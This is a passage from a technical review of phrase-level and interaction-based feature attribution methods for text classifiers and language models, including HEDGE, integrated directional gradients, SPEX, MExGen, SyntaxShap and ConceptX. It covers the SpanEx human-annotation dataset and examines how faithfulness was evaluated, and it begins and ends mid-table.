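| Sampling and occlusion | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| GradSHAP (additive) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Phrase alone, no context | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary removal | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

Contextual decomposition, the leading earlier method, splits the numbers inside the network into a part due to the phrase and a part due to everything else. On BERT, sampling and occlusion beat it by a wide margin. On the LSTM, running the model on the bare phrase did as well as sampling 20 contexts.

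These results are more useful as history of the subject than as evidence about faithfulness, because both correlations measure agreement with something outside the model being explained.

### Letting interactions build the hierarchy

Jin and colleagues took their SST-2 hierarchy from grammar. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) introduced HEDGE, which builds a hierarchy from the model's behaviour instead. HEDGE starts with the whole text and considers every point where it could cut a span in two. For each possible cut, it calculates the interaction between the two sides with the four-term formula used for "not good", averaging over the presence or absence of neighbouring spans. It cuts where the interaction is weakest and repeats until only single words remain.

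HEDGE explains the label that the model predicted. For "not good" that label is negative, so the interaction becomes +0.75 and the two words should stay together until late. But as Chen and colleagues write the rule, the "weakest" interaction is the one with the lowest value, including its sign. A pair with a strong interaction against the predicted label would therefore be among the first to separate, even though its words affect each other just as much.

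HEDGE scores a span by running the model on that span alone, with padding everywhere else, and subtracting the output for the best competing label from the output for the predicted one. In the example, "not" scores 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, "good" scores 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80, and "not good" scores 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The two words' scores sum to −0.70, so the phrase's score has the opposite sign. For the negative review "a waste of good performance", the highest-scoring span was "waste of good". This span shows how "good" lost its positive effect, but it is not a grammatical phrase.

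Chen and colleagues' deletion test used the single words at the bottom of the hierarchy, so it provides little evidence about the phrases. Deleting HEDGE's top words from SST-2 sentences lowered BERT's probability for its predicted label by an average of 0.479, compared with 0.464 for the top words chosen by ordinary one-word removal and 0.134 for those chosen by LIME.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, work in the opposite direction, from words upwards. They take any existing attribution method and measure how much the score of one group of words changes when another group disappears:

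$$\phi_{ij} = \bigl|A(g_i) - A_{-g_j}(g_i)\bigr| + \bigl|A(g_j) - A_{-g_i}(g_j)\bigr|.$$

Here $A(g_i)$ is the score of group $g_i$ in the full text, and $A_{-g_j}(g_i)$ is its score without $g_j$. With ordinary removal, the score of "not" changes from −0.80 to −0.05 without "good", and the score of "good" changes from −0.35 to +0.40 without "not". Each change is 0.75, so $\phi$ is 1.50, twice the size of the interaction. The method merges the pair of groups with the highest $\phi$, scores the new group, and repeats until one group contains the whole text. The groups need not be adjacent, so the method can join "has a" in one sentence to "available" in another.

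Ju and colleagues tested the hierarchies on BERT with SST-2 and MNLI, a natural language inference dataset. They removed the same percentage of words for every method, skipping any group that would have pushed the total over that percentage. The figures are average drops in the probability of the predicted label, in percentage points, across eight test conditions.

| Method | Without a hierarchy | With Ju and colleagues' hierarchy |
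|---|---|---|
| One-word removal | 52.5 | 63.6 |
| LIME | 62.5 | 68.5 |

HEDGE reached 54.7. A version that could merge only neighbouring groups did worse than the unrestricted one on both datasets. Merging groups at random helped slightly on SST-2 and hardly at all on MNLI. The small gain on SST-2 may be because a random group in a short sentence often contains a meaningful combination. The gain from unrestricted merging therefore seems to come mostly from the interactions. Part of it may come from the test, which Ju and colleagues acknowledge tends to favour methods that score words by erasing them.

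The two sets of results also differ on LIME. With BERT on SST-2, LIME was far behind HEDGE in Chen and colleagues' test but ahead of it in Ju and colleagues' test, by 56.6 points to 46.7 when padding replaced the top 20% of words. Differences in LIME's setup could explain this, and they make small gaps between methods in either paper hard to trust.

### Integrated directional gradients

Integrated directional gradients (IDG) avoid deleting phrases while computing the scores. Ballestero Ribó (2025), in *Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients*, a master's thesis from the University of Barcelona, sets out the method and tests it. A parser first divides the sentence into a tree of grammatical phrases. For each phrase $S$, the method follows the same path as integrated gradients, from the baseline $b$ to the input $x$, but measures how fast the output changes in the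 direction $z_S$, in which only the words of $S$ move:

$$\text{IDG}(S) = \int_0^1 \nabla f\bigl(b + \alpha(x-b)\bigr)\cdot \frac{z_S}{\lVert z_S\rVert}\,d\alpha.$$

It then drops the sign and divides by the total over all phrases in the tree, which gives each phrase a "dividend" $d(S)$. The phrase's final value is the sum of its own dividend and those of all the smaller phrases and words inside it:

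$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} d(T).$$

Under these definitions, no value is negative, and the method restores the sign only for display. A phrase also never scores less than the sum of its parts. This suits words that reinforce each other, but it rules out redundancy, as between "men" and "walking", where adding both words has a smaller effect than the sum of the effects of adding each alone. By design, the value also rises with phrase length, and the whole sentence always scores 1.

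A more basic difficulty is that $\text{IDG}(S)$ contains no separate term for the interaction between words. Multiplying out the integral shows that it is the sum of the integrated-gradients scores of the words in $S$, divided by $\lVert z_S\rVert$, the distance those words move from the baseline. Suppose integrated gradients give "not" −0.425 and "good" 0.025, and each word moves a distance of 1. The phrase then receives a dividend of 0.39, and it would receive the same dividend under the second classifier described above, in which the words do not interact. A high value for a phrase is therefore not evidence that the model combined its words.

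Ballestero Ribó tested IDG on HateXplain, a collection of posts from Twitter and Gab in which annotators marked the words that made a post hateful. Excluding posts that were merely offensive left 13,749. A fine-tuned BERT separated hateful from normal posts with 90.3% accuracy on the 1,376 test posts, and the faithfulness tests used only those it classified correctly. For these tests, Ballestero Ribó removed or kept everything that scored above a threshold, rather than a fixed number of words, and averaged the results over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Higher is better in all three columns.

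| Method | Comprehensiveness area | Sufficiency area | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, words | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients, words | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| IDG, words | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| IDG, phrases | 0.13 | 0.72 | not measured |

For single words, IDG was the least faithful and most plausible method. For phrases, it did about as well as SHAP did for words. Ballestero Ribó concludes that IDG's phrase scores capture the model's behaviour better than its word scores do.

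The design does not support that conclusion well. The thesis did not compute phrase scores with SHAP or integrated gradients, so any method might have improved by the same amount. A given threshold also selects more text at higher levels of the tree, because the scores at each level add up to 1 and are higher when there are fewer phrases. At the top, the entire post has a score of 1, so every threshold selects all of it. This improves the results of both tests, just as selecting a whole prompt improves the gap. Ballestero Ribó recognised that long spans inflate the scores and gave higher levels less weight. This reduces the problem, but words and phrases still do not have the same token budget.

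### Interactions in long inputs

Most of these methods examine only some interactions, which they select using grammar, neighbouring spans or pairs. A text of 100 words contains about 75 million groups of five words, and earlier software for calculating interactions of any size could handle only about 20 inputs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) raised this limit to about 1,000.

SPEX relies on the observation that only a few interactions usually matter. It represents the output for any set of masked words as a sum of Fourier coefficients, one for every possible group of words. For "not good", the coefficient of the pair is a quarter of the interaction, −0.1875. SPEX looks for the few large coefficients without listing the rest:

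1. It chooses sets of words to mask so that the results mix many coefficients together. Because few are large, many of the mixtures contain only one that matters.
2. It shifts the masks in a planned way. Each shift flips the sign of a coefficient or leaves it alone, depending on which words belong to the group.
3. It reads the pattern of signs as a message that identifies the group, using an error-correcting code of the kind that protects data on a noisy line.
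4. It subtracts the coefficients it has found, which exposes others, and repeats the decoding.

The computation grows roughly as $s \times d \times n$ instead of $n^d$, where $n$ is the number of inputs, $d$ the size of the largest interaction and $s$ the number of interactions that matter. The number of model runs grows with the logarithm of $n$, so going from 100 inputs to 1,000 increases the runs by half.

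Kang and colleagues define faithfulness differently from the deletion tests. They mask random sets of words and measure how well the recovered coefficients predict the model's output:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \bigl(\hat f(S) - f(S)\bigr)^2}{\sum_S \bigl(f(S) - \bar f\bigr)^2}.$$

Here $\hat f$ is the prediction, $\bar f$ is the average output, and 1 is a perfect score. On film reviews with DistilBERT and two question-answering datasets with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SPEX improved on methods without interactions by up to about 20%. In "Her acting never fails to impress", it found the combination of "never" and "fails", whereas single-word methods gave each word a positive score. It also helped explain an error by GPT-4o mini on a puzzle in which a trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The strongest harmful interaction joined both uses of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever",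 which suggests the model responded to the familiar version of the puzzle.

In HotpotQA, one of the question-answering datasets, people had marked the sentences needed for each answer, and SPEX recovered more of them than other interaction methods. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that these annotations are a flat set that doesn't show how the pieces combine. The annotations can confirm that SPEX found the right sentences, but not that it found the right interactions.

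SPEX still needs about 20,000 model runs to explain one output with 100 inputs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut this by a factor of about ten. They found that when several inputs interact strongly, smaller groups of them usually do too. If three words matter together, for example, pairs of those words tend to matter as well. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, dropping one member from a leading interaction left another leading interaction more than 80% of the time. ProxySPEX masks words at random, records the model's outputs and fits gradient-boosted trees to them, a standard technique that builds up combinations step by step. It then extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees and keeps only the largest, of which about 200 were enough.

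The saving in time was about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP, a model of images and text. This was smaller than the saving in runs because fitting the trees also takes time. In Butler and colleagues' tests, explaining one 512-word review still took 9,000 to 37,000 runs. With these numbers of runs, SPEX often did no better than a linear model without interactions, while ProxySPEX was 15% to 25% more faithful than that model. However, ProxySPEX does badly when a group of words matters but its parts do not.

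Neither method looks for phrases. An interaction can join any words in the text, and both papers acknowledge that long lists of interactions are hard to read. But once the coefficients are known, an analyst can estimate the joint effect of any phrase by evaluating $\hat f$ with and without it, without running the model again. The reported $R^2$ may overstate how reliable this estimate is, because a good fit to heavily masked texts does not guarantee a good fit to nearly complete ones. Random masks almost always leave between 40% and 60% of a 300-word review, whereas removing a five-word phrase leaves 98% of it.

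## What counts as a coherent phrase?

Researchers have used three criteria to decide whether a group of tokens forms a meaningful unit: whether it is a constituent in a grammatical analysis, a complete subtree in a dependency analysis, or a span that people mark as meaningful. The phrase "two women" meets all three, but the criteria can give different results even for a four-word sentence.

### Grammar and meaning

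A constituent is a word or group of words that functions as a unit in the structure of a sentence. Linguists identify constituents with tests. In "Two women are running", for example, "they" can replace "two women", and "two women" can stand alone as the answer to "Who is running?". "Women are" fails both tests. The tests sometimes contradict each other, so linguists usually apply several.

A dependency analysis instead links each word to the word it depends on. A subtree is a word together with everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly. Universal Dependencies' *Syntax* describes one such scheme, designed to work across languages, in which function words such as "are" depend on content words such as "running". The subject also depends on "running", so the subtree of "running" is the whole sentence, and "are running" is not a complete subtree because it leaves out the subject.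 It is also incomplete in the many other dependency schemes that make "running" depend on "are".

The table applies the criteria to this sentence. Its last column follows Ray Choudhury and colleagues' analysis of the case where the other sentence is "Two men are walking".

| Span | Constituent | Complete dependency subtree | Meaningful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Two women" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
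| "are running" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "women" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "are" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "women are" | No | No | No |

The word "are" meets both grammatical criteria, since most theories count single words as constituents, and it is a complete subtree because no other word depends on it. A longer phrase can also meet both criteria without having a meaning of its own. In "He kicked the bucket", meaning that he died, "the bucket" is a constituent and a complete subtree, but it doesn't refer to anything. Universal Dependencies leaves most idioms unmarked because it records grammar rather than meaning.

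Subtrees therefore need some adjustment before they can serve as phrases. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) cuts each sentence into subtrees below a maximum length and then merges some of the fragments. Its rules would rejoin "are" with "running". It also splits any subtree that other words interrupt. In "A man came in who was limping", the subtree of "man" would become two phrases, "A man" and "who was limping".

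### The SpanEx dataset

Ray Choudhury and colleagues built SpanEx in 2023 to record which spans people connect when they justify a label. Of its 7,071 instances, 3,865 come from SNLI, a natural language inference dataset whose premises are image captions, and 3,206 come from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset that pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia. Ray Choudhury and colleagues treat evidence that supports a claim as entailment, evidence that refutes it as contradiction, and evidence that does not settle it as neutral. They discarded the 16.8% of FEVER instances with several evidence sentences, which would have needed links within the evidence.

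Three university-educated professional annotators marked each instance, after training on 200 instances from each source. They marked spans at two levels. A high-level span is the longest unbroken run of tokens that has meaning by itself, is shorter than the whole text, and has a defined relation to a span in the other text. A low-level span is the shortest one that still has meaning and has such a relation. There are three relations, one of which has two directions. A hypernym is a more general term.

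| Relation | Example (premise, then hypothesis) | Label it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "two young children", "two kids" | Entailment |
| Hypernym in the hypothesis | "French dinner", "dinner" | Entailment |
| Hypernym in the premise | "a couple", "two married people" | Neutral |
| Antonym | "one tan girl", "a boy" | Contradiction |

Software added pairs of identical wording as synonyms and marked any remaining spans as unmatched. These spans matter most in neutral instances, where the hypothesis often contains a detail missing from the premise.

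Under this definition, a span's boundaries depend on the text it is compared with. Given "wash their hands in a sink" and "wash their hands", annotators should mark both as high-level spans, with the shorter one as the hypernym. If the second text were "wash their hands in a bowl", "sink" and "bowl" would be a low-level pair. Constituents and subtrees, by contrast, come from analysing each sentence separately.

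The SpanEx annotators saw a constituency tree as a suggestion, although they didn't have to follow it, so we can't tell from their annotations how often people would choose constituents unprompted. They also saw the correct label before they began, so their spans justify a known answer and may differ from the ones they would have used to reach it.

### Where annotators put the boundaries

Low-level spans averaged between 1.06 and 1.42 tokens, while the length of high-level spans varied with the relation. The next table compares the high-level lengths with the share of distinct high-level span pairs that all three annotators marked with identical boundaries. The shares are calculated from the published counts.

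| Relation | SNLI, average tokens | SNLI, exact agreement | FEVER, average tokens | FEVER, exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 2.8 | 38% | 2.5 | 47% |
| Hypernym in the hypothesis | 3.8 | 26% | 6.2 | 6% |
| Hypernym in the premise | 4.5 | 9% | 4.2 | 1% |
| Antonym | 4.4 | 14% | 6.5 | 9% |

Annotators agreed most often on synonyms, which also had the shortest spans. Span length is probably only part of the reason, since two names for the same person are easier to match than two conflicting descriptions of an event.

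Exact matching is strict for pairs because each pair has four boundaries. If two annotators agreed on each boundary 85% of the time, independently of the other boundaries, they would agree on all four only 52% of the time. Ray Choudhury and colleagues therefore also tried relaxed matching, which counts two pairs as the same if their spans share at least one token in each text. The table again gives shares of distinct pairs.

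| Spans | Exact: all three annotators | Exact: only one | Relaxed: all three annotators | Relaxed: only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, high-level | 24% | 52% | 65% | 11% |
| FEVER, high-level | 33% | 47% | 68% | 17% |
| SNLI, low-level | 11% | 54% | 20% | 45% |
| FEVER, low-level | 15% | 61% | 33% | 44% |

At the high level, relaxed matching removes most of the disagreement, because the annotators had usually connected the same parts of the two texts but started or ended them at different words. Relaxed matching is lenient, since it counts a single shared word as a match, so the true rate of agreement probably lies between the two figures.

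Low-level disagreement arises instead because annotators often chose different words, which Ray Choudhury and colleagues regard as complementary reasons for the same label. Most of these spans are one word long, so there is little room to disagree about boundaries, and relaxed matching helps less. The FEVER figures at this level are less certain, because the published number of distinct pairs rises from 3,957 to 4,744 under relaxed matching, when merging pairs should make it fall.

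Where all three annotators marked the same pair, they usually gave it the same relation. Ray Choudhury and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement. Kappa was between 71 and 92 with exact matching and between 69 and 88 with relaxed matching. These figures probably overstate how clear the relations are, because knowing the label narrowed the choice before an annotator had considered the words. The rules allowed antonyms only in contradictions and required at least one in each, and Ray Choudhury and colleagues returned annotations that broke the rules.

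Annotators also disagree about span boundaries in datasets other than SpanEx. *A Study on Agreement in PICO Span Annotations* (2019) found very low exact agreement, among crowd workers and among medical experts, on which passages of medical literature describe a trial's patients, treatments and outcomes. People also disagree when they highlight individual tokens. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports agreement on highlighted words of 0.49 for HateXplain and 0.62 for a Portuguese dataset of offensive comments, where 1 is perfect agreement.

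There is often no single correct phrase boundary. If one annotator marks "two women" and another marks "women", both answers are defensible, but exact matching against one annotator would count the other's answer as wrong. A fairer test gives credit for overlap, compares the method with several annotators, and uses the agreement between them as the standard of success. It also needs to penalize excess length, because a span that covers the whole sentence overlaps with every annotation.

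### Did classifiers rely on the same spans?

Ray Choudhury and colleagues then tested whether the spans that people marked also mattered to models. They fine-tuned six classifiers (four versions of BERT and two of its successor, RoBERTa) and applied the comprehensiveness, sufficiency and post-hoc accuracy tests to the human annotations. They compared the results with two baselines. Random Phrase takes a random span from each text, and Part Phrase pairs one human-marked span with a random span from the other text. If a model depends on the relation between two marked spans, removing both should have a larger effect than removing either baseline pair.

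The table shows comprehensiveness on SNLI for the relations that should matter most to each label. Scores are per removed token, averaged over models and annotators, and higher is better.

| Label and relation | Low-level | High-level | Part Phrase | Random Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction: antonym | 0.215 | 0.088 | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Neutral: hypernym in the premise | 0.105 | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
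| Entailment: hypernym in the hypothesis | 0.058 | 0.031 | 0.076 | 0.042 |
| Entailment: synonym | 0.043 | 0.029 | 0.076 | 0.042 |

For contradiction and neutral, the human spans beat both baselines at both levels. The margins are larger at the low level but hard to interpret, because the detailed results list the baselines only at the high level and dividing by the number of tokens favours short spans. Other low-level relations are a better comparison for low-level antonyms because they are about equally short. In contradictions, removing antonyms lowered the probability by 0.215 per token, compared with 0.020 or less for hypernyms and synonyms, a difference too large for length to explain.

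Entailment is the main exception on SNLI, since the Part Phrase baseline beat both relevant relations. The test itself may be responsible, because deleting a matching pair removes a claim along with its evidence, so the label can survive even if the model had used both spans. For example, take the premise "Two young children are playing" and the hypothesis "Two kids are playing". Deleting the synonyms leaves "are playing" in both texts, which still looks like entailment. Deleting "Two young children" from the premise and a random word such as "playing" from the hypothesis leaves "Two kids are", which the premise no longer supports. The sufficiency results fit this explanation. When the models received only the marked spans, synonyms and hypernyms preserved the probability of entailment better than either baseline.

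High-level FEVER spans are the other exception. The Part Phrase baseline had the best comprehensiveness score for all three labels, whereas at the low level the expected relation outranked the other relations each time. Ray Choudhury and colleagues suggest that the long FEVER spans contain many extraneous words. The baseline's phrase lengths, which were drawn from the annotations, may also have given it an advantage. If they were drawn from all high-level FEVER spans together, they would have averaged about 3.4 tokens, because short synonyms are so common, while antonym spans averaged 6.5.

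The 36 comparisons covered every combination of two datasets, two levels, three labels and three measures. An expected relation ranked best in 64% of them and in the better half in another 31%.

Removing the relevant spans also had a larger effect on the model when all three annotators had marked them than when only one or two had. Ray Choudhury and colleagues take this as a sign that models and people share the same inductive biases, or tendencies to generalise in a particular way. A simpler explanation is that some instances contain only one decisive pair. Annotators would then all mark that pair, and the model would have nothing else to rely on. Where a text contains two separate contradictions, annotators may choose different ones, and deleting one leaves the other in place.

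Two of the BERT models relied much less on the relevant spans in FEVER. Their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, were 86.2% and 87.2% on the full test set but 68.9% and 46.8% on the annotated instances. Ray Choudhury and colleagues see this as further support, since the models that relied less on the human spans also made more mistakes. But the annotated instances were mostly a random sample of the test set, and the other four models scored above 81% on them. A drop this large in only two models could also come from a technical fault, such as a difference in how the text was prepared.

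All of this evidence concerns classifiers from 2023, fine-tuned for two tasks that require comparing two short texts. The antonym result is good evidence that these models used some of the same words as people did. Ray Choudhury and colleagues left generative models to future work.

### Coherent phrases and influential tokens

None of the three criteria for coherence involves running the model, so a coherent phrase may have had no influence on the output. In the earlier example, "are running" is a coherent phrase, but the classifier responded only to "men".

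A model can also depend on tokens that don't form a phrase. In "The film is not, as its makers claim, good", "not" reverses the effect of "good", but a single span containing both words must also include "as its makers claim". *PE* (2024), which introduces a method for building hierarchies of word groups, warns that explanations limited to unbroken spans may miss such long-range connections. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) traces this to the models' design, in which attention relates all the words in a text in parallel, so a model doesn't have to combine neighbours first. That argument shows only that models can combine distant words, but Ju and colleagues' results suggest that they do, since hierarchies that could join separated words did better in deletion tests than those that could not.

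Sun found a similar divergence when comparing explanations with human annotations on SNLI and FEVER. Span pairs matched the annotations more closely than lists of single tokens did, but scored lower on comprehensiveness. Explanations based on Shapley values scored higher on comprehensiveness but matched the annotations less closely. The span pairs may have matched better partly because the annotations were also pairs of spans.

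## What changes when the text is divided into phrases before scoring?

When an analyst divides the text into phrases first, the attribution method removes or keeps each phrase as a whole, so it scores phrases directly. This requires fewer runs of the model, but it doesn't measure the separate effects of the words within a phrase.

### How much grouping saves

Software usually groups tokens with a feature mask, a list that gives every token a group number. For "Two women are running", the mask 1, 1, 2, 2 makes "Two women" one unit and "are running" another. Tokens with the same number always appear or disappear together.

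Grouping tokens into phrases reduces computation most for exact Shapley values. A text of 60 tokens has $2^{60}$ subsets, and a model that processed a million of them per second would need more than 36,000 years. Grouping the tokens into 12 phrases of five leaves $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets. For methods that remove one unit at a time, the same grouping only reduces the number of runs from 60 to 12. Practical Shapley software samples subsets instead of running them all, so for most users grouping mainly gives a more precise estimate from the same number of runs.

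Of the $2^{60}$ subsets, only 4,096 keep or remove each phrase as a whole. Using only these subsets gives the model fewer broken sentences, so its responses are easier to interpret. But if "not" and "good" share a phrase, the model never receives "good" without "not". The phrase's score then includes the interaction between the two words, but that interaction can't be separated from their individual effects.

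### MExGen, step by step

MExGen, the method that Monteiro Paes and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in 2025, explains summaries and answers that a model bases on a supplied text. It works from large units to small ones:

1. It divides the text into sentences, phrases and words, using a grammar parser. Phrases have at most ten words. The analyst can exclude parts that need no score, such as punctuation, instructions or the question itself.
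2. It drops sentences from the text, runs the model on what remains, and converts each new output into a number. From these numbers it calculates a score for each sentence.
3. It rescales the scores so that the lowest is −1 and the highest is 1. It then selects the sentences that are among the top $k$ and, if the analyst has set a threshold, also reach it.
4. It splits only the selected sentences into phrases or words, and scores these together with the sentences it left whole.

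Monteiro Paes and colleagues illustrate MExGen with a two-sentence text about Beyoncé and the question of where she was born. The model answers that she was born and raised in Houston. MExGen keeps the first sentence whole, because it only lists her professions, and splits the second into units such as "Born", "raised" and "in Houston".

Suppose an article has 20 sentences, each with 20 words in four phrases. Removing one word at a time takes 400 model runs. Removing one sentence at a time takes 20. Splitting the three highest-scoring sentences into phrases then leaves 17 sentences and 12 phrases, and removing each of these in turn takes another 29 runs, for a total of 49.

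The second step needs a way to turn text into a number, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues call a scalarizer. If the model's probabilities are available, MExGen measures how likely the original output $y$, with $\ell$ tokens, remains after a changed input $x$:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

When a model returns only text, as many commercial models do, MExGen compares the new output with the original, for example by the similarity of their embeddings or by whether one entails the other. In the Beyoncé illustration, the model gives the original answer when the text contains "Born and raised in Houston", which scores 1.0. When the text contains "Born in Houston" instead, the model answers "She was born in Houston", which scores 0.4. Removing the second sentence lowers the score to 0.01.

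The choice of scalarizer affects the ranking. For summaries by DistilBART, a small summarization model, rankings based on log probability had a correlation of only 0.43 to 0.58 with rankings based on the five text comparisons. Rankings based on two of those five, embedding similarity and BERTScore (which matches the tokens of two texts by their embeddings), had a correlation of 0.91 with each other.

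To calculate the scores, MExGen can simply remove one unit at a time, or use one of two methods adapted to expensive models. C-LIME, like LIME, fits a linear model to the results of many deletions:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi(z^{(i)})\bigl(w^{\top}z^{(i)} - S(x^{(i)})\bigr)^2.$$

Here $z^{(i)}$ records which units remain in the $i$-th changed text, $\pi$ weights the texts, and the fitted weights $\hat{w}$ are the scores. LIME uses thousands of changed texts by default, regardless of the input's length. C-LIME uses about five or ten per unit and drops at most two or three units at once, so every changed text stays close to the original.

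L-SHAP approximates Shapley values by considering only a unit's neighbours. If $N_s$ is the set of units near unit $s$, and $x^{(A)}$ is the text without the units in $A$, the score is

$$\xi_s = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{A\subseteq N_s,\;|A|\le K}\binom{|N_s|}{|A|}^{-1}\bigl[S(x^{(A)}) - S(x^{(A\cup\{s\})})\bigr].$$

With two neighbours on each side and $K=2$, there are 11 sets $A$, so each unit requires at most 22 runs. Twelve phrases need at most 264 runs instead of 4,096. The number of runs grows linearly with the number of units, but the method cannot detect an interaction between distant phrases. C-LIME can drop two distant phrases together, but its linear model has no term for their interaction.

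### MExGen's results

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing the top-ranked units until at least 20% of the tokens were gone. They ranked units by score per token so that long phrases would not gain an advantage by removing more text. The table gives the area under the curve, where higher is better. The scales differ between rows, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. XSUM and CNN/DM are collections of news articles for summarization, and SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. PartitionSHAP, the main competing method, also scores spans, but it forms them from a flat sequence of tokens without a grammar parser.

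| Dataset and model | PartitionSHAP | One unit at a time | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBART | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 17.2 |
| XSUM, Llama-3-8B | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| CNN/DM, DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/DM, Flan-UL2 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| CNN/DM, Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.3 | 26.4 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 58.8 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
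| SQuAD, Llama-3-8B | 38.5 | 54.9 | 57.0 | 56.4 |

All three versions of MExGen beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight rows, although PartitionSHAP had at least as many model runs. Even the version that removes one unit at a time did so, which suggests that the choice of units contributed to the lead. On XSUM with DistilBART, Captum's version of LIME did clearly worse than C-LIME with the same units and number of runs, so the units were not the only cause. Keeping the test texts close to the original also seems to help, though the evaluation may favour that strategy because it too removes only a small part of the text.

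Another test compared MExGen with rankings the models produced when prompted to identify the units that mattered most to their summaries. With log probability as the measure, C-LIME scored 18.9 on XSUM and Granite-3.3-8B's own ranking scored 9.5. The gap was much smaller for the larger DeepSeek-V3 on CNN/DM, where C-LIME scored 14.1 and the model's ranking scored 13.5. Removing one unit at a time only tied with the model's ranking there.

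None of these experiments compared phrases with tokens under the same attribution algorithm. They are good evidence for MExGen as a whole, but they do not show how much of its performance comes from using phrases.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company about explanations of DistilBART's summaries of ten XSUM articles. Asked which explanation better showed how the model had produced a summary, 57% chose the one based on BERTScore and 35% the one based on log probability. Participants also rated C-LIME as more faithful than L-SHAP (p = 0.011), although the two had performed almost equally in the deletion tests. Participants could not observe what the model had depended on, so their answers measure how convincing the explanations were, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues largely acknowledge. *CafGa* (Boyle, 2025) let users choose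 the segments themselves, and participants found the results more useful than MExGen's.

### Grammar as a filter: SyntaxShap

Grammar can also reduce the number of word combinations to test without treating phrases as units. *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) uses a dependency tree to select which sets of words to test when explaining a model's next token. Each set must consist of every word above some level of the tree, plus any selection of words from that level.

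In "Two women are running", "running" is at the top, "women" and "are" are below it, and "Two" is below "women". To score "women", the method measures the effect of adding it to three sets: the empty set, "running", and "are running". An ordinary Shapley value would use all eight subsets of the other words. The score is the average of the three effects:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{S}\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\bigr],$$

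where $S$ runs over the $N_i$ allowed sets. The scores still belong to single words, and they no longer have to add up to the total change in the output.

Amara and colleagues kept the top-scoring half of the words and measured the total change in the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens, where a smaller change is better. On everyday stories with Mistral 7B, SyntaxShap scored 0.612, compared with 0.660 for LIME and 0.705 for removing one word at a time. With GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, one-word removal did better than SyntaxShap, at 0.253 compared with 0.357. The Mistral results are hard to trust because scoring words at random gave 0.657, which beat every established method in the comparison. Removing half the words may damage the input too much for this test to distinguish good rankings from bad ones.

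### Selecting words that carry meaning: ConceptX

*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) introduced ConceptX, which scores only words that carry substantial meaning. A parser picks out content words, such as nouns and verbs, and ConceptX looks them up in ConceptNet, a network of general knowledge. It treats words with more links in the network as richer in meaning. Articles, prepositions and other function words receive no score and stay in the text throughout.

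The method's units are therefore not always phrases. In "Two women are running", they would be "women" and "running". Like phrase-level attribution, the method uses units set by the analyst before scoring and is meant to keep the sentence readable.

ConceptX samples many sets $S$ of content words to keep. It can delete the others, but it can also replace them in place, either with neutral words chosen by GPT-4o mini or with antonyms. It then runs the model and compares the response $f(S)$ with a target text $t$, which is usually the original response:

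$$v(S) = \cos\bigl(\text{Emb}(f(S)),\,\text{Emb}(t)\bigr).$$

A word's score is the average of $v$ over the samples that include the word, minus the average over the samples that omit it. If the analyst sets the target to a word such as "harmful", the scores instead show which words move the response towards that quality.

Amara and colleagues mainly compared ConceptX with TokenSHAP, a 2024 method that samples similarly but scores every token and deletes those left out of each sample. On short prompts from the Alpaca dataset, they kept the top-ranked words and measured how similar the new response was to the original. ConceptX matched or outperformed TokenSHAP on Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o mini, but its advantage was clear only when the explanation kept more than half of the words.

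In 240 instructions that ended with "You are a woman" or "You are a man", ConceptX ranked the gendered word first or second more than half the time, while TokenSHAP did so less than 10% of the time. Part of this gap arises because ConceptX scores fewer tokens. If a prompt has 20 tokens and ConceptX scores eight of them, a random ranking would put the gendered word in the top two 25% of the time for ConceptX and 10% for TokenSHAP. Also, a high rank is correct only if the gendered word influenced that response.

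In the third comparison, each method selected the most important word in a film-review sentence, and Amara and colleagues deleted it. The table shows the average change in the probability of the original sentiment.

| Method that chose the word | Gemma-3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.132 | 0.133 |
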